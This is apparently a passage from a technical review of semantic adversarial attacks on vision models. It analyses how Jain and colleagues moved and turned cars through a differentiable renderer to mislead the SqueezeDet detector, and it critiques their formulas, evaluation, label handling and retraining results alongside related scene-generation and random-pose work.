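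Jain and colleagues use three standard pixel attacks to find the change $\pi$ to the scene description $\theta$. The gradient that comes back through the renderer is $\nabla_\theta L$.

The simplest rule is the iterated sign step, the semantic version of an attack known as iterative FGSM (fast gradient sign method):

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k)\big).$$

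The sign function keeps only whether each gradient component is positive or negative, so every parameter moves by the full step $\alpha$ each time, however weakly it affects the detector.

The plus sign makes $L$ rise, which would be right if $L$ were a loss. But Jain and colleagues define $L$ for this rule as the raw score of the correct class, so the formula as printed would raise the model's confidence in the right answer. The plus should be a minus, so that each step lowers the score. The error is probably only in the printed formula, since the images they generated did mislead their classifiers.

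A second rule takes projected gradient steps:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \Pi\big(\theta_k + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k)\big).$$

If a step leaves the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest point inside it. The allowed set contains every scene within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and Jain and colleagues also assume that the projection keeps cars on the road. This rule has no sign function, so a steep gradient produces a long step. It needs the same correction as the first rule if $L$ is a score.

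The third rule, named after Carlini and Wagner, has no fixed bound. It minimises the size of the change and the distance from success together:

$$\min_\pi\ \|\pi\|_p + c\, f(\theta+\pi).$$

The function $f$ should be positive while the model is still right and zero once it errs. With $\Phi_i$ for the raw score of class $i$, the paper prints

$$f = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}\Phi_i - \Phi_t,\ 0\Big),$$

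which reaches zero when class $t$ has the highest score. That suits a targeted attack, in which $t$ is a particular wrong class. Jain and colleagues describe their attack as untargeted, though, and if $t$ is the true class, $f$ is already zero for every image that the model gets right. The best change would then be no change. An untargeted attack needs the difference the other way round, $\Phi_t - \max_{i\neq t}\Phi_i$. For a detector, a tester could use the confidence in the car minus the threshold at which a box counts.

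The constant $c$ sets the weight given to a change's success relative to its size. Jain and colleagues use 0.1. At that value, moving away from the original scene improves the objective only if $f$ falls by more than 10 per unit of change. Turning an object by 0.1 radians, for example, would have to narrow the gap between the raw scores by more than 1.

For street scenes, the search used only the sign step. This rule has no projection, so the only limit on the total change is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

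### Objectives for a detector

An attack on an image classifier has one score to lower, that of the correct class, but a detector produces thousands of candidate boxes, each with coordinates, a confidence and class probabilities. Which of these outputs the attack targets largely determines the kind of error it causes.

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, used pixel attacks to show that changing the objective changes how a detector fails. All their attacks used the same update rule, a sign step with projection. Minimising the training loss for an empty image made objects vanish from the output, and recall collapsed. Maximising the loss for the boxes that the detector had originally drawn made it fill the image with confident false boxes, and precision collapsed. Minimising the loss for the original boxes with wrong class labels made the detector mislabel objects.

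On one version of the YOLOv3 detector, mAP fell from 83.4 to 0.3 for vanishing, 1.4 for false boxes, and 1.7 or 4.6 for mislabelling, depending on how the wrong class was chosen. Counting false positives and false negatives distinguishes these failures better than mAP does, although *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) notes that a mislabelled object raises both counts. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) also separates mislabelling, which it produces by lowering class confidence, from failures to locate an object.

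| Quantity to change | Direction | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the boxes on the car | Down | Missed car |
| Confidence of boxes on empty road | Up | False alarm |
| Probability of the class "car" | Down | Wrong class |
| Overlap between the predicted box and the car | Down | Badly placed box |

Moving a car changes only the pixels around the car, its shadow and its reflections, so a pose search is probably less able than a pixel attack to cause false alarms in parts of the scene far from the car.

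Jain and colleagues attacked the confidence term of SqueezeDet's training loss. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2016), in *SqueezeDet*, define this term using anchors, which are preset boxes spread over the image. For each labelled object, the anchor that overlaps it most is responsible for detecting it. With their published weights, the term is

$$L_{conf} = \frac{75}{N}\sum_{\text{responsible}}(\gamma-\gamma^G)^2 \;+\; \frac{100}{M}\sum_{\text{others}}\gamma^2 ,$$

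where $\gamma$ is the predicted confidence, $N$ the number of objects and $M$ the number of remaining anchors. The target $\gamma^G$ is not 1 but the IoU between the predicted box and the labelled one.

Raising this loss therefore does not necessarily make the detector miss the car. If the detector gives the only car in a scene a confidence of 0.95 with an IoU of 0.90, the car contributes $75 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.2$ to the loss. Lowering the confidence to 0.5 would raise that to 12. But the confidence starts above its target, the IoU, so the loss falls at first as the confidence drops, and rises if the confidence increases slightly. If the program treats the target as a constant, following the gradient will make the detector more confident about the car.

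False alarms add very little to this loss. With one car and 20,000 other anchors, a fully confident box on an empty patch of road adds only $100/20{,}000 = 0.005$. The YOLOv3 loss that Chow and colleagues used does not divide by the number of empty anchors, which probably helps explain why maximising it produced so many false boxes.

A tester looking for missed cars would do better to directly minimise the highest confidence among all "car" boxes that overlap the car well. If the search lowers only one anchor's confidence, a neighbouring anchor may still produce a correct box, which the detector will output instead.

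### Three steps of a search

In an example with invented numbers, a car is parked 20 metres ahead and the detector finds it with a confidence of 0.93. The search keeps the distance fixed but may change the car's sideways position by up to 0.25 metres and its heading by up to 5 degrees. It takes sign steps of 0.1 metres and 2 degrees to lower the confidence.

At the starting pose, the confidence rises by 0.4 per metre to the right and falls by 0.010 per degree clockwise. The program therefore moves the car left and turns it clockwise, then renders the new scene and computes the gradient again.

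| Step | Gradient per metre right | Gradient per degree clockwise | Total shift to the left | Total turn clockwise | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.010 | 0.10 m | 2° | 0.84 |
| 2 | +0.8 | −0.020 | 0.20 m | 4° | 0.69 |
| 3 | +1.2 | −0.030 | 0.30 m, clipped to 0.25 m | 6°, clipped to 5° | 0.59 |

The third step would have taken the car past both bounds, so the projection clips its pose to them. If a box counts as a detection at a confidence of 0.5 or higher, the detector still finds the car and the search has failed. Without clipping, the third step would have lowered the confidence to 0.48, and the tester would have reported a missed car. A failure rate from such a search means little unless the tester also states the bounds.

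Sign steps also never get shorter, so the car may jump back and forth across the worst pose once it gets close. The program should therefore keep the worst result it has seen, not just the last one.

### Metres, radians and vertices

Projected gradient steps show most clearly why each kind of parameter needs its own step size. With the first gradient in the example and $\alpha = 0.25$ for every parameter, the car moves $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$ metres. If the program stores the heading in degrees, the car turns by only $0.25 \times 0.010 = 0.0025$ degrees. If it stores the heading in radians, the gradient is 0.57 per radian and the car turns by 0.14 radians, or 8.2 degrees. The second turn is about 3,300 times as large as the first, although only the unit has changed. Sign steps avoid this problem, but the tester still has to decide how many degrees of turn should go with a tenth of a metre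 of movement.

A car is harder to keep plausible when the search changes its mesh vertices instead of its position. Changing the position moves all the vertices together and preserves the car's shape, but when the vertices are themselves parameters, each one moves in its own direction, and a sign step of 0.1 metres would crumple the bodywork. Jain and colleagues therefore used a step of 0.15 for pose and 0.002 for vertices in one of their classifier experiments. In street scenes, they used 0.01 for both position and heading, 0.025 for the mesh, 0.05 for colour and 0.25 for weather. They chose these values by having three people inspect the images independently.

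The bounds need the same care. In another classifier experiment, the bound on pose was 3.0. If that is in radians, like the ranges for random sampling, it permits a turn of 172 degrees, which is a large change.

A single distance would be convenient, and for a rigid object one exists. Brégier, Devernay and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the Pose of any 3D Rigid Object and an Associated Distance*, derive a measure from geometry alone, without a hand-picked weight between metres and angles. A simple measure in this spirit is the root mean square distance that the points of the car move. For a car footprint 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, shifted by $t$ metres and turned by a small angle $\psi$ about its centre,

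$$d^2 = t^2 + r^2\psi^2, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{4.5^2+1.8^2}{12}} \approx 1.4 \text{ metres}.$$

A turn of 5 degrees then counts as much as a shift of 12 centimetres, and the clipped pose in the example is 28 centimetres from the start.

This works for one rigid car but not for the whole scene description. If 10,000 vertices each move by 1 centimetre, the Euclidean length of that change is 1, the same as for moving the car by 1 metre. Jain and colleagues note that a good measure should also approximate human perception, and that adding a change is more complicated for weather or background. Physical distance does not match the change in the image either, since the example car shifts about ten times as far in the image when it moves sideways as when it moves the same distance away.

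### Labels have to move with the car

The rear of the example car is 63 pixels wide. If the search moves the car half a metre sideways, its box shifts by 17.5 pixels. The old and new boxes then share 45.5 pixels of width and together cover 80.5, so their IoU is

$$\frac{63-17.5}{63+17.5} \approx 0.57 .$$

Suppose the tester scores the new image with the old label. A detector that draws a perfect box around the car gets an IoU of 0.57, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails the 0.7 threshold commonly used for cars. At 0.7, the evaluation would record a false positive and a missed car even though the detector made no mistake.

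If a box of width $w$ shifts only sideways, the largest shift that still passes an IoU threshold $\tau$ is $w(1-\tau)/(1+\tau)$. At a threshold of 0.7, this is 11 pixels, or 32 centimetres for the example car. The 25-centimetre shift in the worked example is smaller, but it would still matter if the evaluation averages over ten thresholds. A box that fits the moved car perfectly would have an IoU of 0.76 with the old label, so it would fail at four of them.

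An outdated label also distorts the search if the objective depends on the label, as SqueezeDet's confidence loss does. After the half-metre shift, a detector with a perfect box and a confidence of 1 should have zero loss for that car. With the old label, the target drops to 0.57 and the loss is about 14, the same as if the label were correct and the detector's confidence had fallen to 0.57. A search that raises this loss can appear to progress just by sliding the car away from its label.

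Jain and colleagues kept the original labels for their street scenes, arguing that their step sizes were small enough for the old boxes to remain valid. A tester can check such a claim by scoring the correct new boxes against the old labels as if a detector had predicted them. A score below 100% means the old labels contain errors.

Computing new labels is usually easier. The renderer already computes where every vertex of the car appears in the image, and the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest vertices give the bounding box. The program should also update the other cars' labels, because the moved car may now hide part of one or uncover another.

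### Keeping the scene plausible

A small change can still produce an impossible scene. If two cars are parked 20 centimetres apart, moving one by 25 centimetres pushes it into the other. Several requirements apply to almost any street scene:

- The whole footprint of the car lies on the road or in a parking space, not just its centre.
- No two footprints overlap.
- The wheels touch the ground. On a flat road, a pose of two coordinates and a heading guarantees this. On a slope, the program has to take the car's height and tilt from the road surface.
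- The heading fits the lane or the kerb, within some tolerance.
- A person can still see the car in the image.

The last requirement keeps the search from succeeding by hiding the car. Moving a car behind a van may be the easiest way to lower a detector's confidence in it, but a detector shouldn't be penalized for missing a car that nobody could see. The program can check this by counting the car's visible pixels and comparing that count with what it would be if nothing stood in front of the car.

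The heading tolerance is harder to choose, and it should depend on what the tester wants to learn about. A search that allows only headings within 5 degrees of the lane will never find a failure caused by a badly parked car, but if it allows any heading, many of the failures it finds will involve cars standing across the road.

One way to enforce these requirements is projection, which moves an invalid pose to the nearest valid one. It works well for simple limits, such as a range of positions. It is less suitable for overlaps, because after a long step the nearest free space may be on the far side of the neighbouring car, and the car could jump there. A more cautious method is to shorten each step until the scene passes every check. If the original scene was valid, the car can always stay where it is.

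A penalty adds a term to the objective for each violation. This keeps the search smooth, but the result may still break the rule slightly. Suppose the confidence falls by 0.4 for each metre that the car moves into its neighbour, and the penalty is $\lambda o^2$ for an overlap of $o$ metres. The search settles where the penalty rises as fast as the confidence falls, at $o = 0.4/(2\lambda)$. The cars overlap by 20 centimetres with $\lambda = 1$ and by 2 millimetres with $\lambda = 100$, and no finite $\lambda$ removes the overlap entirely.

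Rules can also determine how the program describes the scene. The program can describe a parked car by its position along the kerb, its gap to the kerb and its angle relative to the kerb, instead of by two free coordinates and a heading. Most of the rules then become simple ranges. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a programming language for generating scenes, uses descriptions of this kind. By default, it places a car at a random point on the road, facing in the direction of traffic. A four-line program produces badly parked cars, half a metre from the kerb and turned by 10 to 20 degrees.

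By default, Scenic also requires objects to stay inside the workspace, not intersect, and be visible from the ego vehicle. Users can add requirements that must always hold or that need to hold only with a given probability. Fremont and colleagues point out that without such rules, placing a dozen cars at random gives scenes with cars facing sideways or passing through each other. Another command adds random noise to a car's position and heading in an existing scene while still enforcing all the rules. Scenic draws scenes at random, without gradients, but a tester could use the same rules to check poses from a gradient search.

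### Scene generation with explicit knowledge

In their survey of driving scenarios, Ding and colleagues distinguish between knowledge that shapes the distribution scenes are drawn from and knowledge that restricts changes to an existing scene. In *Semantically Adversarial Driving Scenario Generation with Explicit Knowledge Integration*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2021) combine a learned distribution with written rules.

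The method represents a scene as a tree whose root is the whole area. If a region contains more than one object, the program divides it into four smaller regions and repeats the process in each. A region with one object becomes a node that stores the object's properties, and an empty region becomes a placeholder. The number of cars can therefore vary from scene to scene.

A rule such as "this car faces along its lane" applies to a single node. Other rules link a node to its children in the form "if the parent satisfies A, every child must satisfy B". In a toy example, all children of a blue node must be red.

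The method first trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each tree into a short vector $z$ and reconstructs the tree from it. For driving, the training data are vehicle poses and lane information from Argoverse, a collection of recorded traffic. The search then works on the vector:

1. Start from a random $z$.
2. Change $z$ so that the model under test performs worse on the resulting scene.
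3. Decode $z$ into a tree and correct every node that breaks a rule.
4. Find a new vector $z'$ whose tree is close to the corrected one, without moving far from $z$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 4 solves

$$z' = \arg\min_{z'}\Big(L_K + \tfrac12\|z-z'\|^2\Big),$$

where $L_K$ measures the mismatch with the corrected tree. Checking the rules is cheap compared with running the model under test, so it makes sense to alternate between the two. Because the formula weighs the rules against the distance from $z$, it works partly like a projection and partly like a penalty, and small violations can remain.

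Ding and colleagues tested the method on four models that label the points of a laser scan, not on camera-based detectors. They compared it with Pose Attack, which searches over vehicle poses without the rules. Pose Attack reduced the models' accuracy about as much, and in some cases more, but its scenes contained overlapping vehicles and broke the rules far more often. Comparing the methods only by the drop in accuracy could therefore favor the one that produces impossible traffic. The published violation rate covers only the rules on road layout and lane direction, so it does not directly measure the overlaps.

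Rules can also make the search more effective. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues tried to reconstruct a known arrangement of coloured boxes through a differentiable renderer. From a random start, direct search ended with an average error of 86, and adding two of the rules to its objective did not help (91). The tree model had an error of 135 without rules and 14.5 with them. The comparison somewhat favours the tree model, because its training data included the target scene ten times and its search also used a third rule. But the training data alone doesn't explain the low error, since the tree model without rules had the same data.

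This method starts from a random vector, so unlike the pose search of Jain and colleagues, it has no original scene to compare the result with and no bound on how much has changed. When a model fails on such a scene, a tester has to move or remove the cars one at a time to find out which one is responsible.

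## What happened when this method was tried on a driving detector?

In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2019) moved and turned cars in synthetic street images to mislead SqueezeDet, a small detector built for driving. Changing position and heading together lowered its mAP from 99.4 to 82, although neither change alone lowered it by more than 1.2 points.

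The paper's 2020 revision, *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, puts the details of the detection experiment in its appendices and omits some that the 2019 version gives. A few of the omitted details change how readers should interpret the results.

### How 3D-SDN takes an image apart

A pose search needs an editable scene description, but a street image contains only pixels. *3D-Aware Scene Manipulation via Inverse Graphics* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a system that recovers such a description from an image and then generates the image again from it (re-rendering). The system, 3D-SDN (3D scene de-rendering networks), has three parts.

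The semantic part assigns every pixel to a class such as road, sky or tree.

The geometric part finds the cars and vans and estimates the position, heading, size and shape of each. To estimate the shape, it picks one of eight 3D models and bends it to fit by moving a grid of 64 control points, each of which shifts the nearby bodywork. During training, a differentiable renderer draws the outline of the estimated car, and the training loss penalizes any difference from the outline in the image.

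Distance is hard to judge from a cropped picture of a car, because the crop no longer shows how large the car was in the full image. The network therefore predicts a combined quantity,

$$\tau = t\sqrt{wh},$$

where $t$ is the distance and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the car's box in pixels. A car whose rear covers 63 by 53 pixels at 20 metres has a $\tau$ of about 1,156. At 40 metres the box is half as wide and half as high, so $\tau$ stays the same. The network only has to learn how $\tau$ depends on the type of car and the angle from which the camera sees it, and the program then divides by the known box size to get the distance.

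The textural part compresses the appearance of each car, and of each background class, into five numbers. A generator network produces the whole image from these numbers, the class map, the object outlines, the directions the car surfaces face, and each car's heading. It learned to do this by competing with other networks trained to tell its images from the originals.

To move a car, the program changes its position in the scene description, draws its new outline and surface directions from the 3D model, and runs the generator again to produce a new image. The move uncovers an area that the car had hidden, and Jain and colleagues wrote their own rule for filling this gap in the class map.

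Unlike moving a mesh with a fixed texture, this kind of re-rendering generates the windows, lights and reflections anew each time. This is useful for image editing. When Yao and colleagues turned a car from back to front, the generator removed the tail lights. In a detector test, however, it means that both the car's pose and its generated details change between images.

The starting pose is also only an estimate. On Virtual KITTI, the synthetic dataset used in the attack, the distance error averaged about 4%, or 0.8 metres for a car 20 metres away. The heading estimates scored 0.987, where 1 is perfect. That score would result if every heading were off by 13 degrees, or if 1.3% of the cars were estimated back to front and the rest were exactly right.

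Yao and colleagues tested the edits on 92 pairs of images in which the camera hardly moved but the cars did. They asked 120 people which of two edited images looked closer to the real second image. People preferred 3D-SDN in 77% and 74% of comparisons with two methods that shift and scale the car as a flat picture. Those are weak competitors. The paper also says future versions should handle uncommon appearances and poses better, and that limitation is worrying in a system meant to test a detector on unusual poses.

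### The attack on SqueezeDet

Virtual KITTI imitates KITTI, a set of real driving recordings. It contains 21,260 images from five virtual worlds, each rendered under ten conditions. Jain and colleagues used 6,339 randomly chosen images from it for training. The revised paper reports a test set of 2,082 images.

SqueezeDet was originally trained on KITTI photographs. 3D-SDN leaves visible distortions even in unedited scenes, so Jain and colleagues passed the training images through it unedited and retrained the detector on the results for 24,000 steps. Otherwise, SqueezeDet could have scored lower on the adversarial images simply because it had never been trained on 3D-SDN's output.

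The attack then proceeded as follows:

1. 3D-SDN estimated the scene parameters from an image.
2. The generator painted the scene, and SqueezeDet processed the result.
3. The program computed the confidence term of SqueezeDet's training loss and passed its gradient back through the detector and the generator to the scene parameters.
4. Each selected parameter moved by a fixed step in the direction that should raise the loss.
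5. The program repeated steps 2 to 4 until it had taken six steps.

3D-SDN did not support step 3 at first, because its three parts were trained separately and some operations between them, such as rescaling images, had no usable derivative. Jain and colleagues replaced these operations. They also used a simplified camera model, weak perspective, which treats every point on a car as equally far away, so when a car turns, its nearer end does not grow in the image as it would in a photograph.

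The search stopped at six steps because further steps made the images unintelligible. The renderer therefore limited the search, and the final images may already be close to the point where rendering breaks down.

The pose changes were probably very small. Six steps of 0.01 could change each position coordinate and the heading by at most 0.06. Jain and colleagues do not give units, but if the heading is in radians, the car turned by at most 3.4 degrees. If the position uses 3D-SDN's scale, which expresses an offset in the image as a fraction of the box width, a car 1.8 metres wide seen from behind moved sideways by at most 11 centimetres.

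### What the search found

According to the 2019 version, the comparison of parameters used 50 adversarial images for each combination. Six kinds of parameter give 63 possible combinations, counting each parameter on its own. The table shows all six single-parameter changes and the four multi-parameter combinations whose results the paper reports.

| Parameters changed | Recall | mAP | Change in mAP |
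|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.4 | |
| Colour | 100 | 99.5 | +0.1 |
| Weather | 100 | 98.8 | −0.6 |
| Foliage | 100 | 99.7 | +0.3 |
| Position | 100 | 99.2 | −0.2 |
| Heading | 100 | 98.2 | −1.2 |
| Mesh | 98.7 | 98.7 | −0.7 |
| Position and heading | 100 | 82 | −17.4 |
| Position and mesh | 100 | 80.8 | −18.6 |
| Heading and mesh | 100 | 98.7 | −0.7 |
| Position, heading and mesh | 100 | 65.9 | −33.5 |

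Changing position and heading together lowered the detector's score by 17.4 points, compared with the 1.4 points expected if their separate effects added up. Position had almost no effect by itself, but all three combinations that greatly lowered the score included it.

Searching over heading and mesh together also gave an odd result. It did slightly less damage than searching over heading alone (98.7 against 98.2), even though a perfect search with more parameters would do at least as well. This may be because the sign step can't ignore the extra parameters, as a perfect search could. The difference is only half a point, so it could also be noise.

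Jain and colleagues suggest that moving and turning a car together produces angles and perspectives that rarely occur in datasets. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the small step sizes. A car turned by 3.4 degrees and shifted by the width of a hand is common in traffic, and Virtual KITTI must contain many cars at similar angles. If the result is real, it looks more like sensitivity to small changes than failure on rare poses.

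The small sample is another reason for caution. The 50 images probably contained about 75 to 79 objects, since the 98.7% recall for mesh changes fits one miss out of that many (or two misses out of twice as many). The images were also easy for SqueezeDet, whose mAP without any attack was 99.4 on them but about 86 on a larger set. Jain and colleagues do not say whether they tested every combination on the same 50 images. If the images differed, that could explain part of the difference between combinations.

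Jain and colleagues repeated the test of combined position, heading and mesh changes with 882 adversarial images. SqueezeDet's mAP fell 28 points, from 85.95 to 57.78, so the effect of this combination does not depend on the small sample. They report no larger test for position and heading without mesh changes, so the only evidence that pose alone can do serious damage is the drop to 82 on 50 images. A reader of the revised version could easily miss this, because it gives the same figure and mentions a test set of 2,082 images.

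### Why recall hardly changed

SqueezeDet still found every object in all the combined attacks on the 50 images. In the larger test, recall fell from 93.63% to 93.17%, or about one more missed object in every 220. Yet one of the paper's example images shows a car right in front of the camera with no box around it.

Several things could explain why the example and the table disagree. The example may come from outside the 50 images, and its attack also changed the colour of the cars, which none of the combinations in the table did. The way the evaluation counted boxes may also explain the difference. According to Wu and colleagues, SqueezeDet computes 15,048 boxes for an image of standard size, keeps the 64 with the highest confidence and removes redundant ones. Their analysis of recall ranks boxes by confidence but mentions no minimum. Jain and colleagues do not explain how they computed recall,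 but if they set no minimum either, they may have counted cars whose boxes were not confident enough to appear in the example images.

A recall of 100% on only 77 objects also doesn't rule out misses on other objects. A detector that misses 3.8% of objects still has a one-in-twenty chance of finding all 77.

Recall can fall under a strong enough attack. When Jain and colleagues changed individual pixels instead of scene parameters, SqueezeDet's recall dropped to 2.9 and its mAP to 0.05. They attribute the difference to the fact that an attack can change many more pixels than scene parameters. In their experiment, then, changes to scene parameters mostly damaged the ranking of boxes, while pixel changes made objects disappear from the output.

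If all objects belong to one class and false boxes are spread evenly through the confidence ranking, then with 77 objects and 100% recall, an mAP of 82 corresponds to about 17 false boxes and an mAP of 65.9 to about 40. The false boxes could be second boxes on real cars, boxes on empty road, or cars with the wrong label.

It is harder to tell how the false pedestrians in the example images affect the score. According to the revised paper, the images contain cars and buses but no pedestrians. A box labelled "pedestrian" cannot lower the average precision for cars, because detections in each class are ranked separately. Average precision for pedestrians has no meaningful value when there are none to find, so the false pedestrians may leave the mean unchanged or lower it sharply, depending on how the evaluation program treats a class with no objects.

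### Labels, paint or pose?

Jain and colleagues kept the original labels after changing the pose, so a lower mAP could partly reflect outdated labels rather than the detector's reaction to the pose. This effect was probably small. If a box shifts by 6% of its width, its IoU with the old label is still 0.89, well above the usual threshold of 0.7 for cars. The recall of 100% also suggests this, because it means each old label still had a matching box. YOLOv3, a second detector they tested, scored an mAP of 87.5 on adversarial images made for SqueezeDet. If those images also had the old labels, as seems likely, most of the labels must still have been usable.

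Distortions from the renderer are a more serious problem. SqueezeDet was retrained on re-rendered images, but only ones with every car in its original place. Moving a car creates new distortions that the detector was not trained on, for example where the renderer has to fill in the road that the car used to hide.

The single changes partly check whether image distortions alone confuse SqueezeDet. Moving cars without turning them also leaves gaps to fill and makes the generator repaint the cars, yet it lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Turning them without moving them lowered it by 1.2. So the distortions from either change alone are not enough to confuse the detector. They might still be much worse when cars are both moved and turned, especially since the images were already close to unintelligible.

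3D-SDN's treatment of heading could contribute to this. Yao and colleagues sort headings into 24 bins, each 15 degrees wide, and give the generator only the car's bin. The generator also receives surface directions, which change gradually. If a car turns by 3.4 degrees and stays within its bin, the two inputs no longer match exactly. If it crosses into the next bin, as about 23% of such turns would if headings were evenly spread, the heading input jumps by 15 degrees. A bin number has no useful derivative, so the search cannot take this jump into account. Jain and colleagues mention replacing other non-differentiable operations but not this one, so they probably kept the bins.

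The gradient also passes through the generator, so the search finds parameters that lead SqueezeDet to make errors on the generated image. The same poses may not cause errors in a photograph. For instance, a slight turn might make the generator add a dark patch next to the car, which SqueezeDet detects as another vehicle. A real car in the same pose would not produce the patch, so this would be a weakness of the generator and detector combined.

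A control with random poses would help distinguish these explanations. It would move and turn each car by the same amounts as in the attack, but in random directions, and pass the images through the same generator. If mAP also fell to about 82, the drop could not be attributed to the search, and distortions from moving and turning the cars would be the leading explanation. If mAP stayed near 99, the direction of the movement would matter, though the search could still be exploiting the generator. Jain and colleagues used random poses as a baseline in their classification experiments but not for detection.

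Only a test with a different renderer could rule out the generator as the cause of the detector's failures. Virtual KITTI's images come from virtual worlds, so a tester could in principle place the cars in the computed poses in the original 3D scenes and render them there.

Jain and colleagues do not say how they chose their test images, which may also be a problem. Each moment in Virtual KITTI appears under ten conditions, such as different weather. If the test images came from the same random selection as the training images, about 96% of them would have another version of the same moment in the training set. SqueezeDet could then have partly memorised where the cars are, and any change of pose might remove that advantage. Yao and colleagues avoided most of this overlap by training on the first or last 80% of consecutive frames in each world and testing on the rest.

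### Transfer to YOLOv3

If a pose is difficult for detectors in general, an image that misleads one detector should often mislead another. Jain and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on KITTI and tested it on the adversarial images they had computed for SqueezeDet. Its mAP fell from 91.28 on ordinary images to 87.50 on the adversarial ones. This 3.8-point loss is about a ninth of SqueezeDet's largest loss on the 50 images.

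So most of the performance loss was specific to SqueezeDet. This is evidence against distortions so severe that any detector would fail, but it also makes it unlikely that the search found poses that are hard for detectors in general. To find a particular detector's weaknesses, a tester would have to run the search on that detector rather than rely on a ready-made collection of difficult scenes.

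The comparison is imperfect because YOLOv3 was trained on photographs, while SqueezeDet was also trained on re-rendered images. Jain and colleagues describe the ordinary images only as benign test inputs. If those images had not passed through 3D-SDN, part of the 3.8 points could come from the generator's style. They do not rule out better transfer with other settings, which they did not try because generating the images took so long.

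### How realistic were the images?

People rated the realism of the detection images at 4.74 out of 10 on average. Jain and colleagues blame the renderer's poor quality. They also write that the changes "do not alter the geospatial positioning/orientation of the objects", which contradicts their description of the attack. Either the sentence is a mistake, or people rated images from an attack that changed something else, such as colour or weather, in which case the rating would not apply to images with moved cars.

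Two automatic measures gave conflicting results. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and its average of only 0.10 suggests almost no difference. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, with 0 for the most similar, and its average of 0.52 suggests a large difference. In the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, images edited with 3D-SDN had an LPIPS of only 0.13 when compared with the real target images. Moving a few cars slightly should not change the whole image four times as much, although the two papers may not have computed LPIPS in the same way.

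### Retraining on the failures

Jain and colleagues also used adversarial images to improve SqueezeDet. They replaced 1,547 of the 6,339 training images, about a quarter, with adversarial ones and retrained the detector on the mixture. In a second experiment, they trained it further on the 1,547 adversarial images alone. The 2019 version gives these results:

| Training | mAP, adversarial images | mAP, ordinary images | Recall, adversarial images | Recall, ordinary images |
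|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 57.78 | 86.17 | 93.17 | 93.6 |
| Retrained on the mixture | 72.76 | 84.73 | 92.97 | 93.7 |
| Trained further on adversarial images only | 72.63 | 79.1 | 92.15 | 91.9 |

Retraining on the mixture raised the detector's score by 15 points on adversarial images and lowered it by 1.4 points on ordinary ones. Retraining on adversarial images alone produced about the same gain but lowered the score on ordinary images by 7 points.

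The 2019 comparison is more reliable than the one in the revised version, which reports that the same retraining gained only 7 points on adversarial images and lost 15 on ordinary ones. Both versions report the same scores for the retrained detector, 72.76 and 84.73, but the revision compares them with 65.9 and 99.4, the original detector's scores on the 50 easy images. The original detector scored only about 86 on the larger set, so most of the apparent 15-point loss almost certainly comes from comparing two different sets of images.

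Retraining on pixel attacks brought no such gain. Mixing pixel-attacked images into the training data left SqueezeDet's mAP on images with changed scene parameters at 56.7, and training further on them alone left it at 55.35. The benefit therefore came from something in the re-rendered adversarial images, not just from extra training on altered images. It could be the new poses and shapes, or the distortions that the generator produces around changed cars. Training on randomly moved cars from the same generator would have helped tell these apart.

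Jain and colleagues also trained one detector on both kinds of attack, one after the other. When pixel attacks came last, its mAP was 65.7 on images with changed scene parameters and 75.15 on pixel attacks. When scene changes came last, its mAP was 73.8 on scene changes and 7.65 on pixel attacks. They explain this by the regions of image space that each kind of training covers. A simpler explanation is that the detector largely forgot the pixel attacks during the second round of training. Developers who want protection against both should probably mix them during training.

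The gain may also be smaller against a new attack, because Jain and colleagues appear to have tested the retrained detector on images computed for the original one. The YOLOv3 result shows that such images can lose much of their effect on another detector, even one never trained on them. A stricter test would run the search again on the retrained detector and compare the worst scores before and after retraining. Jain and colleagues report such a test for classifiers but not for SqueezeDet.

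### Later work

Yao and colleagues released the code for 3D-SDN, but Jain and colleagues did not release the version they modified for the attack. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to rebuild the missing derivatives, the camera model and the rule for filling gaps, and each of these could affect the result.

Of the methods for generating static street images in Ding and colleagues' 2022 survey, only this one uses a differentiable renderer to find vehicle poses that make an object detector fail. Two related methods build on domain randomisation, which varies synthetic scenes at random so that a model learns to cope with many conditions. Structured Domain Randomization generates vehicle poses with a Bayesian network, a model of how the parts of a scene depend on each other. Adversarial Domain Randomization focuses on parking lots.

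More recent work with differentiable renderers has mostly targeted textures. Neither the 2025 survey by Hull and colleagues nor the UNDREAM framework repeats the SqueezeDet experiment or extends it to a newer detector.

The detection results in this section come from one research group and one image generator, and the search attacked only one detector, SqueezeDet. SqueezeDet dates from 2016, and its designers kept it under 8 megabytes so that it could run on small processors in cars. Its sensitivity to a slight change of pose is weak evidence about newer, larger detectors.

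## Are gradients needed, or does sampling find the same failures?

Jain and colleagues did not try random poses on SqueezeDet, so their detector results cannot show whether the gradient helped. Two experiments on image classifiers compared sampling with gradients from a differentiable renderer, and some form of sampling worked better in both.

### Three million random poses per object

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) looked for poses in which the image classifier Inception-v3 mislabels a familiar object. They bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the best 30, including 20 vehicles. Each image shows one object against a plain grey background. The object's pose is defined by six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. Yaw turns the object about the vertical axis, as when a car changes heading, while pitch tips it forwards or backwards and roll tips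 it sideways.

The random search draws each angle from the full circle and places the object anywhere in view, up to a maximum distance. Alcorn and colleagues rendered a million such images of each object under each of three lighting settings. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in 3.09% of its images, which is the source of the 97% misclassification figure. The classifier recognised the umbrella in half of its poses, but the school bus in 3.5% and the jeep in 0.3%.

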